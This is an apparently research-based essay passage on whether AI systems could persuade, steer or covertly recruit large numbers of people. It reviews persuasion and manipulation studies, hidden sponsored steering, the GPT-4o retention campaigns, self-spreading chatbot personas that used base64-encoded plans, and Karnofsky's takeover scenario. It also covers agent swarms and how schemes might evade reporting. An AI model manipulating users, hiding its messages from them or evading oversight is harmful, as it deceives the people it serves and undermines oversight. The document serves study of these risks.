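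It is also unclear why Claude did better. It was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including ones it was not instructed to use. People who feel persuaded may rate their partner highly on everything. The researchers did not repeat the donation test with a slower model, so they can't say whether speed matters as much for donations as for opinions.

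When the researchers contacted the participants again about four and a half months later and offered them another £1, they could no longer detect an effect of either the canvassers or Claude on giving. The models' effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the earlier experiments.

The fading of persuasion matters less for actions than for opinions, because a signature or donation still counts after the person has forgotten the conversation. A requester with a single task could get the result the same day, but one that wanted the same people to help every month would probably have to persuade them again each time, or pay them.

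### Manipulative techniques and their results

A chatbot that relies on guilt or fear is more troubling than one that relies on good arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how often Gemini 3 Pro uses manipulative techniques and how much difference they make. The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, who talked with the model about public policy, investments or health.

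The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and told it not to deceive. They gave a second version the same kind of goal but told it to use manipulative techniques. The control group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI model, which makes this a harder comparison than a chat about recycling.

The researchers used money and some fictitious details to make the choices feel real. In the policy conversations, participants could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that didn't exist. In the investment conversations, they could put an extra $1 into the mix of funds they had chosen, and were told it would be doubled or halved according to past market data. In the health conversations, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, which was also fictitious. Participants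 could not leave the browser window to check any of this, and learned the truth at the end.

The published counts give the following percentages for the three countries combined.

| Act | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donating to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Investing the extra bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
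| Asking to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Paying for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Asking to see a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

Only the differences for petitions and investing were statistically significant. The five-to-seven-point increase for petitions was about half of what the British experiments found, or less. One likely reason is that the cards already contained some of the arguments, so the conversation had less to add. The measures also differ, because these participants only said they would sign, and could do so anonymously.

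The petition result also partly reflects changes in opinion. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view, and counted it only if it also matched the model's goal, so a model could raise the count just by persuading more people to agree with it. If everyone who started out neutral or in agreement with the model stayed on its side, changes of opinion alone would explain about four of the 6.7 extra points for the manipulative version. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether actions can change independently of opinions, though differences between countries offer slight evidence that they can. Participants in India were more willing to act in the policy and health conversations than those elsewhere, although their beliefs strengthened less.

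The researchers asked one version of the AI to use manipulative techniques. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, compared with 8.8% of replies from the version that had only a hidden goal. The manipulative version did not get significantly more people to act in any of the three areas, but it was better at changing some beliefs about investments and health.

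Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. The counts of each technique are rough because a language model identified the techniques. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57.3% of difficult ones.

The version that used far less manipulative language was about as good at getting people to act, so a company that checks its model only for such language could miss much of the model's influence. This also complicates the thresholds AI companies set for manipulation.

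### Steering a choice people were already making

Getting someone to do something new is harder than influencing a choice they are about to make anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

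Among people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among those using a chatbot instructed to promote the books, 61.2% did. The share was 55.5% when the books were labelled as sponsored and people were warned in advance, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, presumably because the chatbot had to promote the books less forcefully, and few people then noticed which books it was promoting.

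The effect is large partly because little was at stake. Everyone was going to choose a book, and most cared little which one. About two thirds of the participants took $1 instead of the book when offered it.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The steering looks manipulative for at least some people, if manipulation means hiding a fact that would have changed their decision. But the share fell just as much among those who had seen the labels all along, so the researchers' explanation of the scheme may have put people off as much as the new information did.

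This suggests that requesters would find it easier to redirect people than to recruit them. For example, an assistant could more easily get someone who is already out shopping to walk past a particular shop than get someone at home to go out and photograph it.

### From percentage points to signatures

Multiplying an effect in percentage points by the number of conversations gives the number of extra actions. At 12.8 points, 10,000 conversations produce 10,000 × 0.128 = 1,280 extra signatures. At 19.7 points, they produce 1,970. If 20% of people would have signed without persuasion, the organiser would see 3,280 signatures at 12.8 points, but the chatbot would be responsible for only 1,280 of them.

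This assumes that 10,000 people will sit through the conversation. The participants did because Prolific paid them about £12 an hour, or £1.40 for seven minutes. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would cost £14,000, or between £7 and £11 for each extra signature. An organiser who had to pay people to listen might do better to pay them to sign instead.

Few people reply to AI-written texts when they aren't paid to. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, a Democratic-aligned group hired a company called Convos to send AI-written texts to more than a million voters. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred voters, according to Deseret News (2026). OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports that another company, Vector Political, sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000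 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The company says that 5% to 10% of people reply, so it may be counting only longer exchanges as conversations.

At one conversation per hundred people texted, an organiser would have to text a million people to get 10,000 conversations. If those conversations had the same effect as in the paid experiments, they would produce 1.3 to 2 extra signatures per thousand people texted. Ordinary text messages with no chatbot raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 2.5 voters per thousand, according to Northeastern Global News, and voting takes far more effort than signing a petition. Conversation might still add something to a plain reminder, but an organiser who can reach a million people may gain more from the reminder itself.

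The effect could also be larger or smaller among people who choose to reply. Supporters who reply may need only a small push, while opponents may reply to argue. In Wisconsin, the group aimed its texts at undecided voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, but the petition experiments suggest that a chatbot is better at getting people to act when they already agree. The group's candidate won easily, but there was no comparison group, so the win is not evidence that the texts worked.

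These percentages are an even less reliable guide to how people would respond to more demanding tasks. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus take little effort or money, and are legal and widely approved of. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let a chatbot get them into trouble, much as the balloon hunters could trust DARPA's name. No ethics board would let researchers ask people to burn a car, so experiments like these can't show how many would refuse.

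### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for their own purposes for three months. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

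The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of these users' conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. After eight weeks, opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation on the subject, of the kind used in paid experiments, shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. They estimate that the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and that the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

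The lack of openings explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect was still just 0.068 among users who did encounter the arguments. The hidden arguments were short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

The study's conditions differed somewhat from ordinary life because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. It also measured opinions, and the petition experiments give good reason not to assume that actions follow the same pattern. A supporter might need only one well-timed sentence to sign a petition. University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a field experiment with AI conversations on WhatsApp around Brazil's October 2026 elections, but its stated aims, too, concern beliefs and trust. A campaign that already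 texts voters could measure actions quite easily by withholding the chatbot from a random tenth of them and checking the public record of who voted.

An assistant that openly asks for a small favour would not have to wait for the subject to come up. Users would know what it was doing, but hiding the persuasion had drawbacks too. Users who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

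## One system and millions of users: requests without payment

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook asked roughly 60 million people to vote. It did not pay them, and it did not have to find them because they were already using the site. It also asked openly, unlike the chatbot in the eight-week experiment.

### Facebook's request to vote

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly divided the adult US users who visited Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,044 people saw the message without the pictures of friends, and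 613,096 saw no message.

Pressing a button is weak evidence of voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

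The faces also raised the share of people who pressed the button, from 17.96% to 20.04%. This increase was more than five times the effect on voting, so most of the extra clicks must have come from people who would have voted anyway or who did not vote. If Facebook had treated a button press as proof of voting, it would have overestimated the faces' effect on turnout.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly added about 60,000 voters, although 0.39% of 60 million is 234,000. The lower figure covers only people whom the researchers could match to a voting record. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) gives the method. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to records from 13 states, which had about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the national total is 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or about 61,000. This assumes that the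 message had no effect on anyone the researchers could not match.

The message also affected people's friends. The average user had 149 friends on the site, about ten of them close, judging by how often they interacted. For each close friend in the group that saw the faces, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends made no measurable difference. The effect per close friend is surprisingly large, since it implies that showing the message to two of your close friends did more to make you vote than showing it to you.

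The researchers repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, using a banner like the one from 2010 and separate News Feed stories about friends who had voted.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Users matched to voting records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout | +0.39 points | +0.24 points |
| Effect of each close friend's message | +0.22 points | +0.10 points |
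| Extra voters, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra voters through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The effect per person was smaller in 2012, but Facebook had more users, so the direct total was higher. Both totals are uncertain. In 2012 the simple difference in turnout was 0.17 points, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 gave a more precise estimate of 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44, or 11,000 to 160,000 extra voters by the same arithmetic. The two experiments point the same way, and together they establish a small positive effect, but its exact size remains uncertain.

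Per person, Facebook's request was about as effective as the ordinary text messages of 2018, but it could reach tens of millions of people on the same day. The 2010 message brought about 340,000 more people to the polls, including friends of those who saw it. That was 0.14% of the voting-age population, but even a small share can matter in a close election, such as Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

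### What an operator has that a recruiter lacks

Recruiters in the earlier cases had to find people and win their trust. A company with a popular assistant already has users who have probably had useful answers from it, and sending a request to one more user costs the company almost nothing.

The company may also know a lot about each person. ChatGPT has been able to draw on past chats since April 2025. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Months of chats about someone's work, health and politics can often show whether that person supports a cause, while a company that texts voters has to guess from a voter file.

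The operator controls the system as well as the message. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and it may well be one, but it also means that a company can change how an assistant talks to a particular group of people without their agreement.

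Perhaps the biggest advantage is that users can't easily compare what they receive. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* points out that everyone in the 2010 experiment took part unwittingly. They knew who was asking and for what, but not that other people were seeing different versions. Someone in the control group could have found out only by looking at another person's screen. This seems fairly harmless, because hardly anyone would have refused to vote after learning that a stranger had seen a plainer banner.

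A reminder to vote would be harmful if the operator chose the recipients by party. Suppose that each of two parties has ten million supporters on a platform. If the reminder has the effect measured in 2010, sending it to all of them adds 39,000 votes on each side and leaves the gap unchanged. Sending it to only one party's supporters gives that party a 39,000-vote advantage, while each recipient sees an innocent request to vote.

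There is no good evidence that a platform has done this. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* includes two screenshots of Google's home page from October 27, 2020, one with a reminder to vote and one without. They show that not everyone saw the same page, but they don't show which voters saw which page. A gradual launch or a routine test would produce the same difference.

Platforms also have little reason to volunteer such information. In 2014, Facebook employees and academics published an experiment in which they removed emotional posts from people's feeds and found that those people's language changed. Critics objected that nobody had consented. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major platform seems to have admitted to a similar manipulation since. The criticism may have stopped companies from running such experiments, or only from publishing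 them.

Comparison is even harder with a chatbot, because two people who ask it the same question get different wording anyway.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Users of an assistant have twice organised on a large scale over the assistant itself. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model. Many users were furious. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

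On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Users campaigned again, but this time the company retired it anyway. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so didn't have the option. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people.

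Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. People circulated petitions, organised community actions, described what the model had done for them and demanded explanations from OpenAI. They asked the company to account for its decisions in more posts than they asked it to keep or restore the model.

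Attachment to GPT-4o was a common reason for wanting to keep it, but not the only one. Of the 22,879 posts in Wu's study that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a smaller study, found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Other people had built their work around the model or resented losing the choice.

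These percentages are approximate. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. So far Wu has checked only the classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and agreement between coders was moderate. Even so, the counts fit poorly with the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the campaign was a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of what users had lost. The campaign was probably a grief reaction for some users and a rational assessment for others.

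### Whether GPT-4o encouraged its defenders

The evidence that GPT-4o played a part in the campaign comes mainly from an OpenAI employee known online as roon. In August 2025 roon reported receiving "quite a few" private messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Roon called this "a bit hair raising" in the post, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) preserves.

The simplest explanation is that people who used GPT-4o for most of their writing used it for this too. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint has already decided to complain. It would be more worrying if GPT-4o had suggested complaining to people who had not thought of it. The conversations would show who raised the idea first, but OpenAI does not seem to have published an analysis of them. Wu's categories don't cover whether a model helped write the posts.

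Even if GPT-4o did suggest it, that would not be coordination, which requires something more, such as giving different people different jobs or timing their actions to produce a combined result. One model gives similar answers to similar questions, so its users can act alike without any plan. Suppose 100,000 people told the model it was about to disappear, and in one conversation out of ten it proposed writing to OpenAI. If everyone who received the suggestion agreed, the company would get 10,000 similar letters from unconnected conversations.

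Nothing published about the campaign suggests that. Posting surged when OpenAI first removed the model and again when it announced the model's retirement, as one would expect of people reacting to the same news. The organising Wu studied also happened in public, under a hashtag.

Attachment can still have political effects that no one planned. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Users' first campaign kept GPT-4o available for another six months. Their second failed, so even unusually devoted users could not stop a company that was determined to retire the model.

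### Personas that spread from one user to another

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users who went further than asking a company to keep a chatbot. They began to post on behalf of a "persona", a character that a chatbot had taken on in their conversations and that claimed to be conscious. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in April. Most cases started with GPT-4o. On the users' accounts, long texts written by the chatbot came to replace posts about their earlier interests. Many of these texts were about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI unity and self-awareness.

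Users spread the personas by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files for moving a particular persona to another model. One Reddit user commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked. Users also founded online communities, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, Lopez estimates that such projects developed in about 30% of cases.

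One exchange comes closer to an AI-written plan for directing people than anything in the GPT-4o campaign. Two users were passing messages between their chatbots when the messages switched to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters, so the users presumably could no longer read what they were copying. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against violence, followed by a schedule for posting on social media and a list of roles for recruits. A recruit's first task was to paste a set text into several AI systems and report back. This is a micro-task with proof of completion, but Lopez gives no sign that anyone was recruited to do it.

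Lopez's evidence has serious selection problems. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts for people who fitted the pattern, and could find only those who posted in public. These people could read and imitate each other, so similar themes in many accounts don't show that the chatbots arrived at them independently. Lopez saw few full conversations. Lopez also had no comparison group, so the apparent risk factors, such as heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism, are hard to interpret.

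The number of people involved is mostly a guess. Lopez, who had recorded 115 cases, estimated in replies to comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. By Lopez's figure, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so 20,000 would be about one in 10,000 of them.

Readers also disputed who was influencing whom. One commenter argued that the users believed they were helping a conscious being in trouble, and that posting strange texts is natural if you believe that. Another thought the users started it and the chatbot amplified their half-formed ideas. Lopez agrees that altruism and curiosity motivated many users, but thinks the chatbots also fed an inflated sense of importance. Lopez thinks the personas most likely spread without intending to, because the ones that got people to post about them were the ones other people came across.

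If that is right, the important number is how many new cases each case produces. The equivalent figure in the balloon contest was 0.8, too low for recruitment to sustain itself. Nobody has measured this number for these personas. About half of the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting such material after August 7, 2025, which suggests that the spread depended on GPT-4o. But OpenAI restored the model to paying users almost immediately, so its removal can't fully explain the drop.

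### When people acted on Claude's words

Reddit posts can't show how often a chatbot leads people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. The companies' own records are better evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without anyone reading them.

They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might be too busy to write to the planning authority and let an AI system do it. If the letter fails to express their view, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they understood the issue.

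It is rarely clear from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

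The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, people had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Typically, they had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". At the researchers' illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000.

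The true rates could be higher, because the method detects regret only if the person returns to the same conversation to express it. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "mild" would still fall within that margin.

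In many of these conversations, Claude directed people in some detail. It wrote romantic messages for them word for word, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and people came back for the next instruction. This is good evidence that some people will follow an assistant's instructions in matters they care about a great deal. But because they had asked for the messages and were pursuing their own aims, the study gives no evidence that the assistant had a purpose of its own.

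In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average where people had acted against their values, presumably because they had noticed doing so. A company that trained its assistant to maximise ratings might therefore teach it to give more orders without meaning to. In a test, Anthropic's own preference model, which scores replies during training, did not clearly favour or penalise such replies.

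### No public evidence of secret coordination

No public evidence shows an AI assistant secretly coordinating its users for its own ends or its operator's. The GPT-4o campaign was public, the Spiral personas look more like a chain letter than a plan, and the people who regretted Claude's messages had asked for them.

However, few people outside the companies could find such evidence if it existed. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their study could not have found it either. If Claude had persuaded a thousand people to write to the same official, each conversation would have looked like ordinary help with a letter. Anthropic could probably search for this, since its tools already group similar conversations.

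Outside researchers would need many volunteers to share their chats. If an assistant with a billion users made an unusual request to one in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people, a random sample of 3,000 volunteers would have a 26% chance of including even one of those people. A single request would look like any other suggestion, so researchers would need at least two to notice a pattern, and the chance of finding two is only 4%. With 50,000 volunteers, that chance rises to 96%, but researchers would recognise the pattern only if the assistant worded the requests similarly enough.

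## How far the cases carry over to an AI system directing millions

Few of the schemes described so far involved very many people. Shor's network in Moldova may have paid more than 100,000 people, but it relied on thousands of human organisers. To judge whether an AI system could direct millions, it helps to work out what a large job would cost and how many people would have to hear about it.

### What 10,000 photographs would cost

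A requester that wants *A* finished tasks has to reach *A*/(*a* × *c*) people, where *a* is the share of them who accept and *c* is the share of those who finish. If 5% accept and 90% of those finish, a requester that wants 10,000 photographs of shop fronts has to reach 10,000/(0.05 × 0.9), or about 222,000 people.

Nobody seems to have measured how many members of the public would accept such a job. The closest evidence comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for which Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. The advertising cost $96.35, or 1.2 cents per person reached, and running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation.

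The table compares a cheap version of the job, on a marketplace where people are already looking for work, with an expensive one that relies on advertising. The marketplace's 5% is the share of views that led to an application in Mehta and Deshkumar's data from RentAHuman. The $10 wage is their median for tasks such as checking a place or finding a person. Figures marked "measured" come from measurements in other settings, because no one has measured them for this job.

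| | Marketplace (low) | Advertising (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept | 5% (measured) | 1.24% (measured) |
| Share of those who finish | 90% (assumed) | 71.6% (measured) |
| People to reach | 222,000 | 1.13 million |
| Contact | $0 (assumed) | $13,200 (measured price) |
| AI conversations, 5 cents each | $560 (measured price) | $700 (measured price) |
| Wages | $20,000, at $2 each (assumed) | $100,000, at $10 each (measured price) |
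| Checking | $500, at 5 cents each (assumed) | $10,000, at $1 each (assumed) |
| Total | $21,060 | $123,900 |

Wages make up 95% of the low total and 81% of the high one. Both acceptance rates are probably too high, because the typical RentAHuman listing paid $25, not $2, and people can chat without getting up. If only a quarter as many would walk to a shop, the requester would have to reach 4.5 million people and spend about $53,000 on advertising.

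Chen and colleagues also ran an advertisement that offered no money. It cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of the model, compared with $2.64 for the paid version, because far more people responded when offered a dollar. Each version had only one small trial, but the result suggests that a requester without its own audience may not save money by leaving participants unpaid.

The formula also doesn't account for where people are. *Location Privacy in Spatial Crowdsourcing* (2017) models acceptance as falling with the distance a worker has to travel, and gives the chance that at least one of *w* workers accepts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*w*, where *p* is each worker's chance of accepting. If *p* also allows for people who accept but don't finish, it is 4.5% in the low case and 0.88% in the high one. For a 90% chance of getting a picture of a particular shop, the requester has to reach about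 50 people near it in the low case and 260 in the high one. If the requester sent out all its offers at once, with an equal number for every shop, it would get about 10,000 photographs, but more than a third of the shops would be missing because others would be photographed more than once. Software can avoid most of this waste by closing each task when a picture arrives.

The requester would need far fewer people if each did many tasks. In a trial of *CrowdCafe*, a phone app that paid for small tasks with coffee and bus tickets, 52 people completed 1,108 tasks, or about 21 each (Kucherbaev, Daniel and colleagues, 2016). At that rate, 470 people could take all 10,000 photographs, and the requester would have to reach only 10,000 to 53,000 people. But someone who photographs 21 shops sees much more of the pattern than someone who photographs one, so a requester with something to hide has a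 reason to use far more people than the work requires.

### What AI makes cheaper

AI saves the most money on individual conversations with workers. If a person had to answer each worker's questions, at an assumed $1.25 per worker, the low total would rise from about $21,000 to $34,000, and the high one from $124,000 to $141,000. Using AI saves 39% in the first case and 12% in the second. The saving matters most for the cheapest tasks, because the cost of explaining a job is small compared with a $10 wage.

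Translation is now almost free as well. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will help with state propaganda, notes that influence operations used to need large budgets and many staff, and that models can now write in dozens of languages at little extra cost. A requester could also use AI to supervise people, which took up much of the organisers' time in Moldova. The AI could also adapt its offers, for example by raising the pay for a shop visit that nobody wants to do.

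The wage bill would not shrink in the same way. At $2 each, a million photographs cost $2 million, however capable the system ordering them. The money also has to reach people through accounts that somebody has opened, in a currency they can spend. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider special currencies for AI agents, but conclude that even these would have to connect to existing markets and work within financial regulation.

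People's time and attention are limited too. The research site Prolific charges a requester about $2.39 for one chatbot conversation, according to Chen and colleagues, but has only around 110,000 active users in the United States. At the acceptance rate for advertising, getting a million photographs would require reaching 113 million people, which only very large platforms can do cheaply. An assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users would need fewer than one in a thousand of them to supply the 1.13 million people in the high case, though how many would agree if asked is unknown.

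### Whether somebody would report it

The more people a scheme involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of *n* people independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. People who turn the job down can report it too, so *n* should include everyone who sees the offer. Suppose *q* is 0.1%. With 1,000 people the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is 99.995%. With 222,000 people, the requester should expect about 222 reports.

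Having many participants doesn't guarantee a report, because people who see nothing wrong have nothing to report. A thousand people who each photograph one shop may all mistakenly think the request is ordinary. Their decisions about whether to report it aren't independent, because they all depend on how the task looks. If there is a 30% chance that it looks innocent to everybody, the chance of a report can't rise above 70%, no matter how many people take part.

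A report also has to help whoever receives it tell a harmful project from an honest one. Some people would complain about an honest delivery map because they dislike strangers photographing shops. If the burglars' map drew the same number of complaints, the complaints wouldn't help distinguish the two.

Platforms and banks can see patterns that no worker sees. A marketplace can notice that one customer has ordered pictures of every jeweller in a city, and a bank can notice 10,000 small payments from one account. A requester could split the orders among several accounts, but it would then have to open and maintain more accounts, any of which could attract suspicion.

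This protection depends on somebody looking for the pattern. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports researchers' advice that platforms look at how accounts behave together instead of judging posts one by one. One of the researchers points out that removing fake accounts lowers a platform's user numbers, which gives it a reason not to look too closely. The protection is weakest if an assistant's operator asks its own users for unpaid favours, because nobody outside the company can then see the pattern.

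### The case for serious risk

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers a much larger danger, asking what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

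Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises of good treatment later. He is replying to the usual objection that the systems would have no bodies and that people could switch them off. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the systems could run safely. Because people would officially own all of it, the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger.

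This plan depends more on a small number of committed helpers than on millions of people doing micro-tasks. But several hundred million AI workers would change the estimate above. They could give every recruit a full-time handler, so supervision would no longer limit the size of a scheme, and they could earn money to help pay the wages. Karnofsky calls his account of how AI systems might avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative", and he leaves for later the question of why they would turn on people. He describes what such systems could do if they tried, and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

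*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) describes a nearer danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. The main worry is false consensus, because people rely on what others seem to think, and a hundred apparently independent voices are persuasive even if one system wrote them all.

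A swarm replaces the people a micro-task scheme would employ, at least when the work is posting. It could also make jobs in the physical world easier to fill by posing as hundreds of satisfied colleagues who assure newcomers that the pay is real. Task scammers already do this on a small scale.

### Propaganda agents in a simulation

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a person telling them how, using a small imitation of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten were operators, who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were inclined to agree with the campaign.

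In one version, each operator knew only the goal. In another, the operators also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they met every five rounds to review the results and received a joint plan based on their suggestions. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
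| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Operators who only knew who their teammates were supported each other about as much as operators who planned together. Orlando and colleagues emphasise this result, which is worrying because investigators might find no central plan or chain of command. But the result fits the first row of the table better than the others. Among ordinary agents, knowing teammates produced only about 60% of the extra re-shares that planning did. The operators' audience did not become more diverse in either case.

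The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can organise themselves, but very weak evidence that people would follow them, because the "ordinary users" were language models too. A fifth of the accounts in the original simulation also belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than a real campaign could expect on a big platform. Ballon reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents, but a larger simulation still can't show how people would react.

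### Reasons to expect less

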